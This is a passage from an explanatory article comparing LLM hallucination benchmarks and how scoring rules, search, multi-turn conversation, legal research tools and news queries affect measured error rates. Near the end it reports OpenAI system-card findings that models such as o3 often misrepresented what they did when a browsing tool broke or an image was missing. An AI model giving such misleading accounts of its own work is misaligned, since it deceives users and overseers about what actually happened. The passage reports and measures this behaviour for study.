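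They ran each model with and without this check, first on the plain questions and then with the scoring rule added to each question. Each cell in the table below gives the score without the check, then with it. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and the net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
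|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the plain questions, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. But it also removed many errors. GPT-5's share of wrong answers, calculated as accuracy minus net score, fell from 44% to 14%, while its accuracy fell by only 7 points.

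When the prompt stated the rule, the check improved both scores for all four models. The accuracy gain is weaker evidence for the check, because Kalai and colleagues changed the method for that condition. Abstaining cannot raise a score that doesn't penalize errors, so they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The net scores are a fairer comparison, and the check improved them whether or not the prompt stated the rule. Penalizing errors would therefore have been enough to encourage adoption of the check, even if the prompt didn't mention the penalty.

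Even without any check, explaining the penalty in the prompt raised Grok 4's net score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. With one exception, the models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. The threshold rule depends on a model's estimate of its chance of being right, and these models overestimated that chance.

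### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users rarely state how confident they want a model to be. A test without a stated grading rule is closer to real use. It could also check whether a model recognizes by itself that a question about a drug dose calls for more caution than one about a film, which open rubrics don't test. Measuring this skill would require evaluators to agree on how bad each kind of mistake is, which Kalai and colleagues consider difficult.

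Grading replies only as correct, wrong or abstaining also leaves no category for useful hedged answers such as "I would guess 1985, but check the register". Kalai and colleagues call their three categories deliberately simple and would like future tests to cover such hedging.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that better models and web search won't bring accuracy to 100%, because some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it. Accuracy scoring will always reward a guess on those questions. The paper proposes changing how accuracy benchmarks are scored, since there are so many of them that they would probably outweigh the effect of a good hallucination benchmark.

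The empirical evidence for this incentive is weaker than the mathematical argument. The experiment shows which scores would favor a particular check, but it doesn't show that developers have rejected such checks to protect their accuracy scores, or that models trained with open rubrics hallucinate less in products. OpenAI's releases suggest that accuracy is not the only consideration, since the company replaced o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which was two points less accurate on SimpleQA and abstained far more often.

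### AA-Omniscience and the 86% figure

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a closed-book benchmark that penalizes errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept the difficult ones. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8).

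The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Under the threshold rule, this penalty of one point per wrong answer makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could cut the penalty to half a point, which would lower the threshold to about 33%.

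Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the per-miss rate with partially correct answers counted among the misses. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, against 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. But Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly. Its wrong answers were 26% of the remaining 84%, or about 22% of all questions, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

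Artificial Analysis (2026) applied the same formula to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reported a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It also reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%. GPT-5.5 missed the other 43% of the questions and gave a wrong answer to 86% of those, or about 37% of all questions. About 39% of the answers it gave were wrong, though a reader could easily take the 86% to mean that most of them were.

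On the technology forum Hacker News, a commenter called aesthesia explained that such a rate does not give the chance of meeting a hallucination in everyday use, which also depends on how often the model lacks the answer and how closely the user's tasks resemble the test. The same commenter quoted an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 36% for Claude Opus 4.8. By those figures, the model answered 19% of all questions wrongly, about half of GPT-5.5's share, but its accuracy was ten points lower.

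OpenAI staff have replied that the test excludes web search and ignores hedging. The lack of search is a good reason not to apply the 86% to ChatGPT, which has browsing on by default, according to the GPT-5 system card. It is a weaker reason not to apply the figure to models used without browsing, which OpenAI acknowledges in the same document is how many developers use them. Jackson and colleagues add that a model needs some knowledge to search well, since it may have to recognize an acronym before it can look up the right thing.

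The complaint about hedging is only partly right. The grader's instructions include an example reply that admits to not knowing who proposed a thought experiment, then offers two possible names, one of them wrong. The grader should label this "not attempted", so a model can hedge without a penalty if it first says that it doesn't know. The instructions make no such exception for a milder hedge, such as "probably Goldman". The prompt also calls for only the answer, with no explanation, which discourages any hedging.

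GPT-5.5 guessed at most of the questions it could not answer, even though that prompt stated that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The 86% figure is therefore good evidence of a tendency to guess.

Some of the labels depend on fine distinctions. If the reference answer is NumPy version 1.5.0, the grader should mark "1.5" as incorrect, even though the instructions describe that reply as correct but incomplete. For a company's profit of 28 million dollars, "28.1 million" is partially correct because it gives too much detail, but for earnings of 100 million, "100.2 million" is fully correct. Changing a label from "incorrect" to "partially correct" lowers the hallucination rate even though the reply is the same. A request for more context counts as not attempted, so a model can also lower its rate by asking more questions, even if it would have hallucinated after getting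 the context.

Version 1.1 of the benchmark, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models scored lower without having changed. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the rankings in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of questions answered correctly at its maximum setting and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 12% of all questions wrong. That is about 13% of the questions it attempted, but roughly 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, because there were so few of them.

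Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest per-miss rates, both at 4%, followed by a small model called LFM3-1.7B at 8%. In a later ranking by Artificial Analysis on the original 6,000 questions, another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A rate that low means the model declined or only partly answered nearly every question it didn't get right. It doesn't measure how many questions the model can answer, so a buyer also needs the accuracy figure. Artificial Analysis now includes the two figures separately in its overall index of model intelligence and gives accuracy twice the weight of the per-miss rate.

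### How a product's instructions move the threshold

AA-Omniscience encourages models to admit ignorance, while SimpleQA asks its questions without saying whether to do so. A deployed product usually has its own instructions, which can change how often the model abstains. For example, a company might tell its support chatbot always to give a direct answer, or to pass the customer to a human whenever it is unsure.

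Kalai and colleagues measured how large the effect can be when they added an instruction to guess to every SimpleQA question.

| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about guessing | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The per-question hallucination rate almost quadrupled, even though the questions and the model were the same. The instruction added answers to about 62% of the questions, and only about one in eleven of those answers was right. GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. With the instruction, it also became slightly more accurate than o4-mini, which scored 20.2% under the same conditions.

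A real system prompt is unlikely to state a numerical penalty, and vaguer wording may have a weaker effect. The right threshold also varies by product. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. An answer that is 40% likely to be right might be good enough for a trivia app, but a maintenance manual should probably refer the reader to the manufacturer unless the model is almost certain. If the trivia app's developers told GPT-5-mini to guess every time, its error rate on questions as hard as SimpleQA's would be far higher than the 20.8% measured without instructions.

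## What changes in long answers and longer conversations

SimpleQA checks one fact per reply, so its results don't measure how errors add up when a model writes several paragraphs. If each claim has an independent chance p of being false, the share of k-claim answers with at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 2%, that share is 18% for ten-claim answers and 64% for fifty-claim answers.

In practice errors cluster, mainly because a model is more accurate on some subjects than on others. Suppose another model also gets 2% of its claims wrong, but all its mistakes fall in the one answer out of ten that concerns one of its weak subjects, where each claim has a 20% chance of being false. Only about 9% of its ten-claim answers contain an error, about half of what the formula predicts. For fifty-claim answers the share is 10%, and longer answers can't raise it further. Claims can also depend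 on one another. A model that gives the wrong year of birth for a scientist will probably also give the wrong age at which she made her first discovery, which puts two false claims in the same answer.

The formula's prediction can also be too low. If a support chatbot ends every ten-claim reply with the same outdated phone number and gets everything else right, 10% of its claims are false. The formula predicts that 65% of its replies contain an error, but every reply does. A deployer who wants a response-level rate should therefore count the replies that contain errors instead of calculating the rate from the share of false claims.

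In a conversation, p may also change from one turn to the next. Each time the user writes, the software usually sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the model's replies. A false statement in the first reply is then part of the text the model uses to generate the third.

### How HalluHard works

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested models on three-turn conversations with long answers. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of AI legal research tools. One is whether a court should admit testimony that a mechanic accused of assault had planned to be a thousand miles away. GPT-5-mini wrote the medical questions from published guidelines and the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers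 had 5 to 30 citations and half had more than 1,000. The programming questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir. Experts in each field reviewed the questions.

A second language model plays the user. It reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, then another after the next answer. Every question in law, research and medicine includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

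A grader can use the citations to check whether each cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a reply cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists but doesn't support the claim, because SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time.

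Checking whether a source supports a claim often requires the full text. SAFE, an automatic grader that many researchers use for long answers, uses only search-engine snippets, which may leave out the relevant passage. HalluHard's grader runs up to five rounds of searches per claim, opens web pages and PDFs, and selects about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. GPT-5-mini then checks whether that text supports the claim.

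For programming, the grader checks the whole reply for packages, versions or functions that don't exist. A reply that calls "read_jsonl" from pandas, a Python library with no such function, would fail. One invented function is enough to fail a reply, so the programming figures are response-level rates, while those for the other three fields are claim-level rates.

To test the grader, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours extracting and checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers. This table shows how often the verdicts matched.

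| Comparison | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's grader and the students' consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| SAFE and the students' consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The grader is good at finding nonexistent sources and somewhat less reliable at judging whether a source supports a claim. If most of its disagreements with the students were in the same direction, a measured rate could be off by around ten percentage points. The size of its advantage over SAFE is also uncertain because the comparison used only about 120 claims.

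### Results with and without search

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 questions in each of law, research and medicine, and checked up to five claims per reply. That gave at most 1,500 claims per model in each field. They used all 200 programming questions.

Without web search, average hallucination rates ranged from 53.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking to 85.1% for the small GPT-5-nano. The tests also included GPT-5.2-thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 with search. Both models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

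| Model | Web search | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Off | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | On | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, taking it from above GPT-5.2-thinking's to below it. The average combines rates per claim in three fields with a rate per reply in the fourth, so it isn't a share of either claims or replies. Across the three fields measured per claim, search lowered the average from 71.5% to 30.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

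Search didn't help in two cases. GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate in law rose by about two points, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate in programming rose by about three, mostly because of its answers about Elixir. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance. But a large benefit from search would have been visible in samples of this size, as it was for GPT-5.2-thinking in programming, where the rate fell by half.

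The research results show which errors search removed. The table below splits the hallucinated claims into those with a bad reference (the source doesn't exist or the citation details are wrong) and those that cite a real source that doesn't support them. The second group's rate is the overall rate minus the first group's.

| Model | Web search | Bad reference | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
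| GPT-5.2-thinking | Off | 28% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | On | 6% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 39% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7% | 23% |

With search, both models mostly cited papers that exist, but for GPT-5.2-thinking the share of claims that misreported a real source hardly changed. These errors are harder for a user to catch because the link works and the paper is on the right topic.

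Fan and colleagues give two likely reasons. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could find in search results but not open. Claude also cited encyclopedic sources much more often, while GPT more often cited research papers. Claude's lower rate may therefore partly reflect a choice of sources that are easier to read, which might not help a user who needs citations to original research.

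These percentages are also a poor guide to how many errors each reply contains. Because the grader checks at most five claims per reply, a model that writes twice as many claims at the same accuracy gets the same score, though its replies contain twice as many errors. The students found about 12 claims per answer. If 30% of claims are unsupported and errors are independent, 99% of 12-claim answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. If errors cluster in certain answers, that share would be lower, but not below 30% if the answers are equally long.

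Longer answers may also explain why extra reasoning doesn't always help. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. As effort increased, both models cited more sources, which gave them more chances to make mistakes.

### Errors over several turns

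In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates tended to rise as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they measured what share of the wrong references in a model's first research answers reappeared in later turns. The share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166).

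Some mistakes carry over from one answer to the next, but repeated references probably account for only a small part of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of its 256 wrong references. The grader checked up to 1,000 claims from its second and third research answers, so ten repeated references would add about one percentage point to the rate for those turns, unless several claims relied on each. This count would miss a mistaken idea that the model repeated with a new citation.

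Another possible cause is that the later questions are harder. In the legal conversations, the simulated user has instructions to ask something "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles". A model that can explain the general rule on hearsay may be unable to name cases that apply it to a particular kind of witness.

In programming, hallucination rates fell from turn to turn. Those conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function or handling one special case. Fan and colleagues suggest that narrower tasks leave less room for invented code. The model's earlier mistakes remained in its context here too, yet rates still fell, so what the user asks next can matter more than how long the conversation has been. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking the same final question with and without the earlier turns.

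### Questions that arrive in pieces

A line of research that began with a 2025 experiment by Laban and colleagues comes closer to such a comparison, because it keeps the task the same and changes only how the user delivers it. Laban and colleagues took tasks that a benchmark states in full and revealed the details over several messages. For example, a user might first ask what a class trip will cost, then give the ticket price, then the number of students, and finally a group discount. By the last message, the model has all the information it would have had in a single prompt.

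Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and, according to *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025), found that performance was 39% lower on average when a task's details arrived over several messages, and more than 60% lower on some tasks. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that, in this study, performance dropped mainly because models made assumptions about missing details and tried to give a final answer too early.

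These results measure how well models complete tasks, and many of the failures are not hallucinations. A wrong sum is a reasoning error under HalluHard's definition, but a model that assumes a ticket price the user never gave has made up a fact. A test that always supplies the full question leaves the model fewer missing details to make up.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* also tests whether removing a model's past replies from the conversation helps. On math problems split in this way, models did worse when their earlier replies stayed in. In some conversations, a detail the model invented early on carried through several turns and led to a wrong final answer. In others, faulty reasoning from an earlier turn led the model to conclude that the problem was impossible. This is more direct evidence of carried-over errors than the repeated references in HalluHard, because the experiment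 varies whether the earlier replies stay in the conversation.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models perform worse in long conversations because they misread what the user wants, not because they lack the necessary ability or are simply unreliable. They report that a method designed to correct this mismatch substantially reduced the performance drop in several models. Their explanation is compatible with the finding about past replies, since a model that misreads a request in the first turn can carry the misreading into later turns.

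Retrieval doesn't solve the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that retrieval-augmented systems were less accurate and less consistent when a question was spread across a conversation than when it was asked all at once. Some lost accuracy as soon as the question was reworded as conversational clues. Others found the right evidence but failed to use it over several turns. At least one model kept nearly all its single-turn performance. With some retrieval methods, combining the conversation into one request recovered the whole loss.

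The size of the drop therefore depends on both the model and the software around it. Two models with equal single-turn scores could perform differently in a chat product. Two products built on the same model could also perform differently if one sends the full transcript each time and the other first rewrites it as a single complete question.

Some methods for reducing hallucination also work less well in conversation. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images and counts how often they mention objects that aren't there. It compares four such methods with the unmodified models on 200 images. Only RLAIF-V consistently reduced the rate. The other three did about as badly as the unmodified models or worse, so improvements on single-turn tests largely failed to carry over. These results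 come from questions about images, and text-only models may behave differently.

### Abstention in long answers

Models declined to answer much less often in HalluHard's long answers than on short questions. Fan and colleagues found this when they ran a separate test of 350 short questions, partly to learn whether models would admit not knowing a fact. Some questions were about things that don't exist, such as the elevation of the fictional Mount Everbriar, and others were about real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of a painting by a lesser-known artist in a local gallery.

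The format probably explains some of the difference. When a short question asks for one fact, a model that doesn't know it can guess or say so. A long answer about cancer drugs can be useful even if the model is unsure of one trial result, so the model rarely has reason to decline the whole request. It could leave out the doubtful detail or mark it as uncertain, but HalluHard shows that models often include details their sources don't support.

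An abstention rate measured on SimpleQA is a poor predictor of how cautious a model will be when it writes a report. For example, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of SimpleQA's questions when Kalai and colleagues gave it no instruction about guessing. In HalluHard, with minimal reasoning and no search, more than 92% of its checked claims in research and medicine were hallucinations. The two tests used different questions, and GPT-5-mini may have reasoned less in HalluHard, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

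HalluHard also counts abstentions differently. Its grader skips hedges and statements of uncertainty, and its claim-level rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims the grader could check. A statement that the model can't verify a case therefore adds to neither number, which makes the rate closer to one per attempted answer than to one per question.

In the short-question test, models also tended to abstain when an artwork or paper was invented and to guess when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that real items, unlike invented ones, leave a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. If so, a benchmark that tests abstention only with invented names will make models look more cautious than they are about a small local company or a little-known paper.

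### HalluHard's rates and deployed rates

HalluHard resembles some professional uses of chatbots more closely than SimpleQA does, but neither benchmark's hallucination rates are the rates in deployed applications. HalluHard's designers wanted a test that would stay difficult as models improved, so they chose demanding fields and asked for detailed citations. Many of the questions are less obscure than SimpleQA's. One is about how survival analysis, a standard branch of statistics, handles incomplete observations. A model could probably explain this correctly from memory and still cite a paper that doesn't contain the explanation.

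The strict grading raises the rates further. In the legal conversations, a reference to the right case with the wrong year counts as a hallucination, as does a claim that the source only partly supports. Claude Opus 4.5's 84.0% rate in research without search therefore includes some true statements with faulty citations, so fewer than 84% of its claims were false. Faulty citations would matter to a lawyer filing a brief, but might not matter to someone asking for a quick explanation.

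Results for OpenAI's GPT-5 models show that a model's score on one of these tests is a poor guide to its scores on the others. The first three rows below give results without web search.

| Test | What the rate counts | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Claims in long answers, mostly on well-documented topics | Best GPT-5 models | About 1% |
| SimpleQA | Short questions answered wrongly | gpt-5-thinking | 40% |
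| HalluHard, research | Claims that their citations don't support | gpt-5-thinking | 87.3% |
| ChatGPT prompts, browsing on | Claims with a minor or major error | gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% |

LongFact and HalluHard both require long answers, yet their hallucination rates are at opposite ends of the range, so length by itself doesn't make most claims wrong. The subject, the demand for citations and the standard of proof affect the claim-level rate much more. Length mainly increases the chance that a reply contains at least one error.

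HalluHard's simulated users are another limitation. For the legal conversations, HalluHard instructs them to write a natural follow-up that builds on the discussion. It doesn't instruct them to change the subject, paste in a contract or insist that a correct answer is wrong, as real users sometimes do. Every conversation also has three turns, so the results can't show whether the hallucination rate levels off or keeps rising over thirty turns.

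The overall average weights the four fields equally, but few products would get equal use across all four. With search on, Claude Opus 4.5 has a lower average hallucination rate than GPT-5.2-thinking but a higher rate in programming.

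## What changes when the application uses search, documents and tools

In a closed-book test, the model only has to write an answer from memory. An application with search also has to write a query, retrieve documents, read them and cite them. Errors can occur at any of these steps, but a closed-book test can reveal only those made in writing the answer.

### Errors from query to citation

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial tools that answer lawyers' questions from legal databases. Its examples show how each step can fail.

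Errors can start with the search query. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, was given a bar exam question about whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful death suit after a plane crash. It retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. A lawyer would have worked out before searching that the issue was negligence.

Even with a good query, retrieval can return the wrong document, because most systems look for text that resembles the query. When researchers asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term. A court decision can also match the topic and still be useless because a higher court has overruled it.

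A reading error occurs when the model has the right passage but misinterprets it. In a case about the online game Second Life, the company behind the game had announced that it would recognize players' intellectual property. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research attributed this position to the court.

While writing, the model can add things that no source contains. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist.

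Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case flagged as bad law. If so, lawyers can't easily check the claims most likely to be false, because those claims have no citations.

The tools list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could compare these with the answers and infer what caused each hallucination. For each tool, the table gives the share of hallucinated responses that each cause contributed to. A response can have several causes.

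| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used a source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoned wrongly or misread the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better retrieval would probably help Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw's tool more often had relevant documents and misused them.

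### SimpleQA with search

Search makes SimpleQA much easier. According to Fan and colleagues, gpt-5-thinking answers 95.1% of the questions correctly with web search and 55% without it. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools get nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified, and they recommend using the benchmark only to test what models know from training.

A score of 95.1% leaves about 212 of the 4,326 questions without a correct answer. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the questions, or roughly 130, are faulty, so these could account for some 60% of the model's misses. A rival system that scored 97% might be more accurate, or it might just match more of the faulty reference answers. The test can still identify a weaker search system, such as GPT-4o Search Preview, which scores 90%, but it does little to distinguish between the best ones.

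The test is also easy to answer with a search engine because every question had an answer online when its author wrote it. Users also ask questions that no page answers, or that pages answer differently. Even with search, about 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's checked claims on HalluHard were hallucinations.

### Commercial legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before running the tests, so that nobody could pick questions the tools had gotten wrong. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. They pasted each question into the products and graded the responses by hand. A second grader independently labeled 48 of the responses and agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of them.

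A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source didn't support. Refusals counted as incomplete, as did correct answers without citations for their main points.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
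| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 18% | 47% | 175 |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had almost the same hallucination rate per question. But Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, rarely gave a complete answer, and nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Westlaw's answers were the longest, so each had more chances to include an error.

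All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without search. But when the two Thomson Reuters products gave a direct answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of retrieval, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it guess more often.

The vendors had promised much more. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The vendors and the researchers disagree partly because they define hallucination differently. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it cited a real case decided by another judge. The answer was false, but the citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that it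 linked to a real document.

After the tests of its product, LexisNexis released a second version and said its promise was "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucinations. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool but granted access after the first results came out, and the researchers tested it in May 2024.

These rates describe products from 2024. Magesh and colleagues say the rates don't estimate how often the tools hallucinate across all lawyers' queries. Only the vendors know what lawyers ask. The study also started a new conversation for each question, so it tested the products' search and writing but not their behavior over several turns.

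### AI assistants and the news

News questions pose another difficulty for search products because the right answer can change within hours. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. They asked 30 real audience questions in 14 languages and rated 2,709 responses.

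| Assistant | Responses with any significant issue | Responses with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini has a large effect on the total. Without it, about 34% of responses had a significant issue.

In one case, Gemini credited Radio France with a claim about Elon Musk but linked to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph, which contained none of the information. Gemini also presented the Radio France program as news, although it was satire. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* concludes that all eight AI search engines it compares are bad at citing news.

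The journalists also marked responses down for missing links and context, so the 45% figure is not a hallucination rate. The share of responses with significant accuracy problems, 20%, is a narrower measure, but it may leave out true statements that the cited source doesn't support.

The results by question show why SimpleQA is a poor guide here. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of responses had a significant issue when the question was how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 47% when it was how many people the Myanmar earthquake had killed and 48% when it was whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. SimpleQA's rules allow questions like the first but exclude the other two, because a death toll changes and whether someone is starting a trade war is open to interpretation.

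Each prompt in the test asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Few users would do this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. The broadcasters also have an interest in the results, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

The assistants seem to have improved between the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, and this one. In the BBC's own tests, the share of responses with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. Refusals fell from 3% in the first study to 0.5% across all the broadcasters in the second.

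The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but other organizations have since run their own tests. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on their answers to 22 questions. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or rules from one part of the UK as UK-wide. A few also changed their answers over time, which a benchmark run once would miss.

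*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a more favorable result. NPR, a US broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than ordinary search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The EBU and BBC used different questions and standards, so comparing the results can't show whether the overall error rate has fallen since 2025.

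### Broken tools and missing inputs

When a search tool fails completely, or a user asks about a file but forgets to attach it, the model should tell the user that something is missing. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports how often two models misled the user instead. One test used browsing tasks with broken tools, and the other used questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, with all the images removed.

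| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% |
| SimpleQA without web access, for comparison | 46% | 40% |

OpenAI calls the first two rows deception rates because they count replies that misrepresent what the model did or how it reasoned. Many of these replies are also hallucinations. For example, a model that describes a chart it never received has no source for the description. But a correct guess presented as the result of a search would be deceptive even though the answer was right.

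The two models' SimpleQA rates are only six points apart, which gives no indication that o3 would be more than five times as likely to mislead a user when browsing fails.

gpt-5-thinking's low rates may not carry over to every kind of failure. OpenAI trained the model on similar tasks, in which it disabled tools, made them return error codes or removed content from the request, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. Some failures are less obvious. A search tool might return last year's price list without any error message, and the model would have little reason to suspect a problem.

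The more often tools break, the more they add to a product's hallucination rate. If browsing failed on 2% of requests and the models behaved as they did in OpenAI's test, o3 would mislead users on 1.2% of all requests and gpt-5-thinking on 0.2%. During a browsing outage, o3 would mislead users on 61% of the requests that need browsing and gpt-5-thinking on 11%.

### Benchmarks that supply the documents

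Some benchmarks give the model the documents it needs, which tests reading and writing but not search. FACTS Grounding, from Google, supplies a long document with a request and checks whether the document supports the response. Vectara, which sells retrieval software, publishes a leaderboard based on summaries. Each model summarizes a set of documents, and a classifier checks the summaries for statements the documents don't support.

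Both are closer than SimpleQA to a product that summarizes reports. Neither tests whether an application can find the right document or detect that a document is out of date, and both give full marks to a faithful summary of a false article.

Fan and colleagues also argue that such tests partly measure how well a model follows instructions. If the prompt says to use only the document and the model adds a true fact from memory, the addition counts as a hallucination because the document doesn't support it. Whether that matters depends on the product. A student might welcome the extra fact, but a bank might not want its chatbot to tell customers anything that isn't in the bank's documents.

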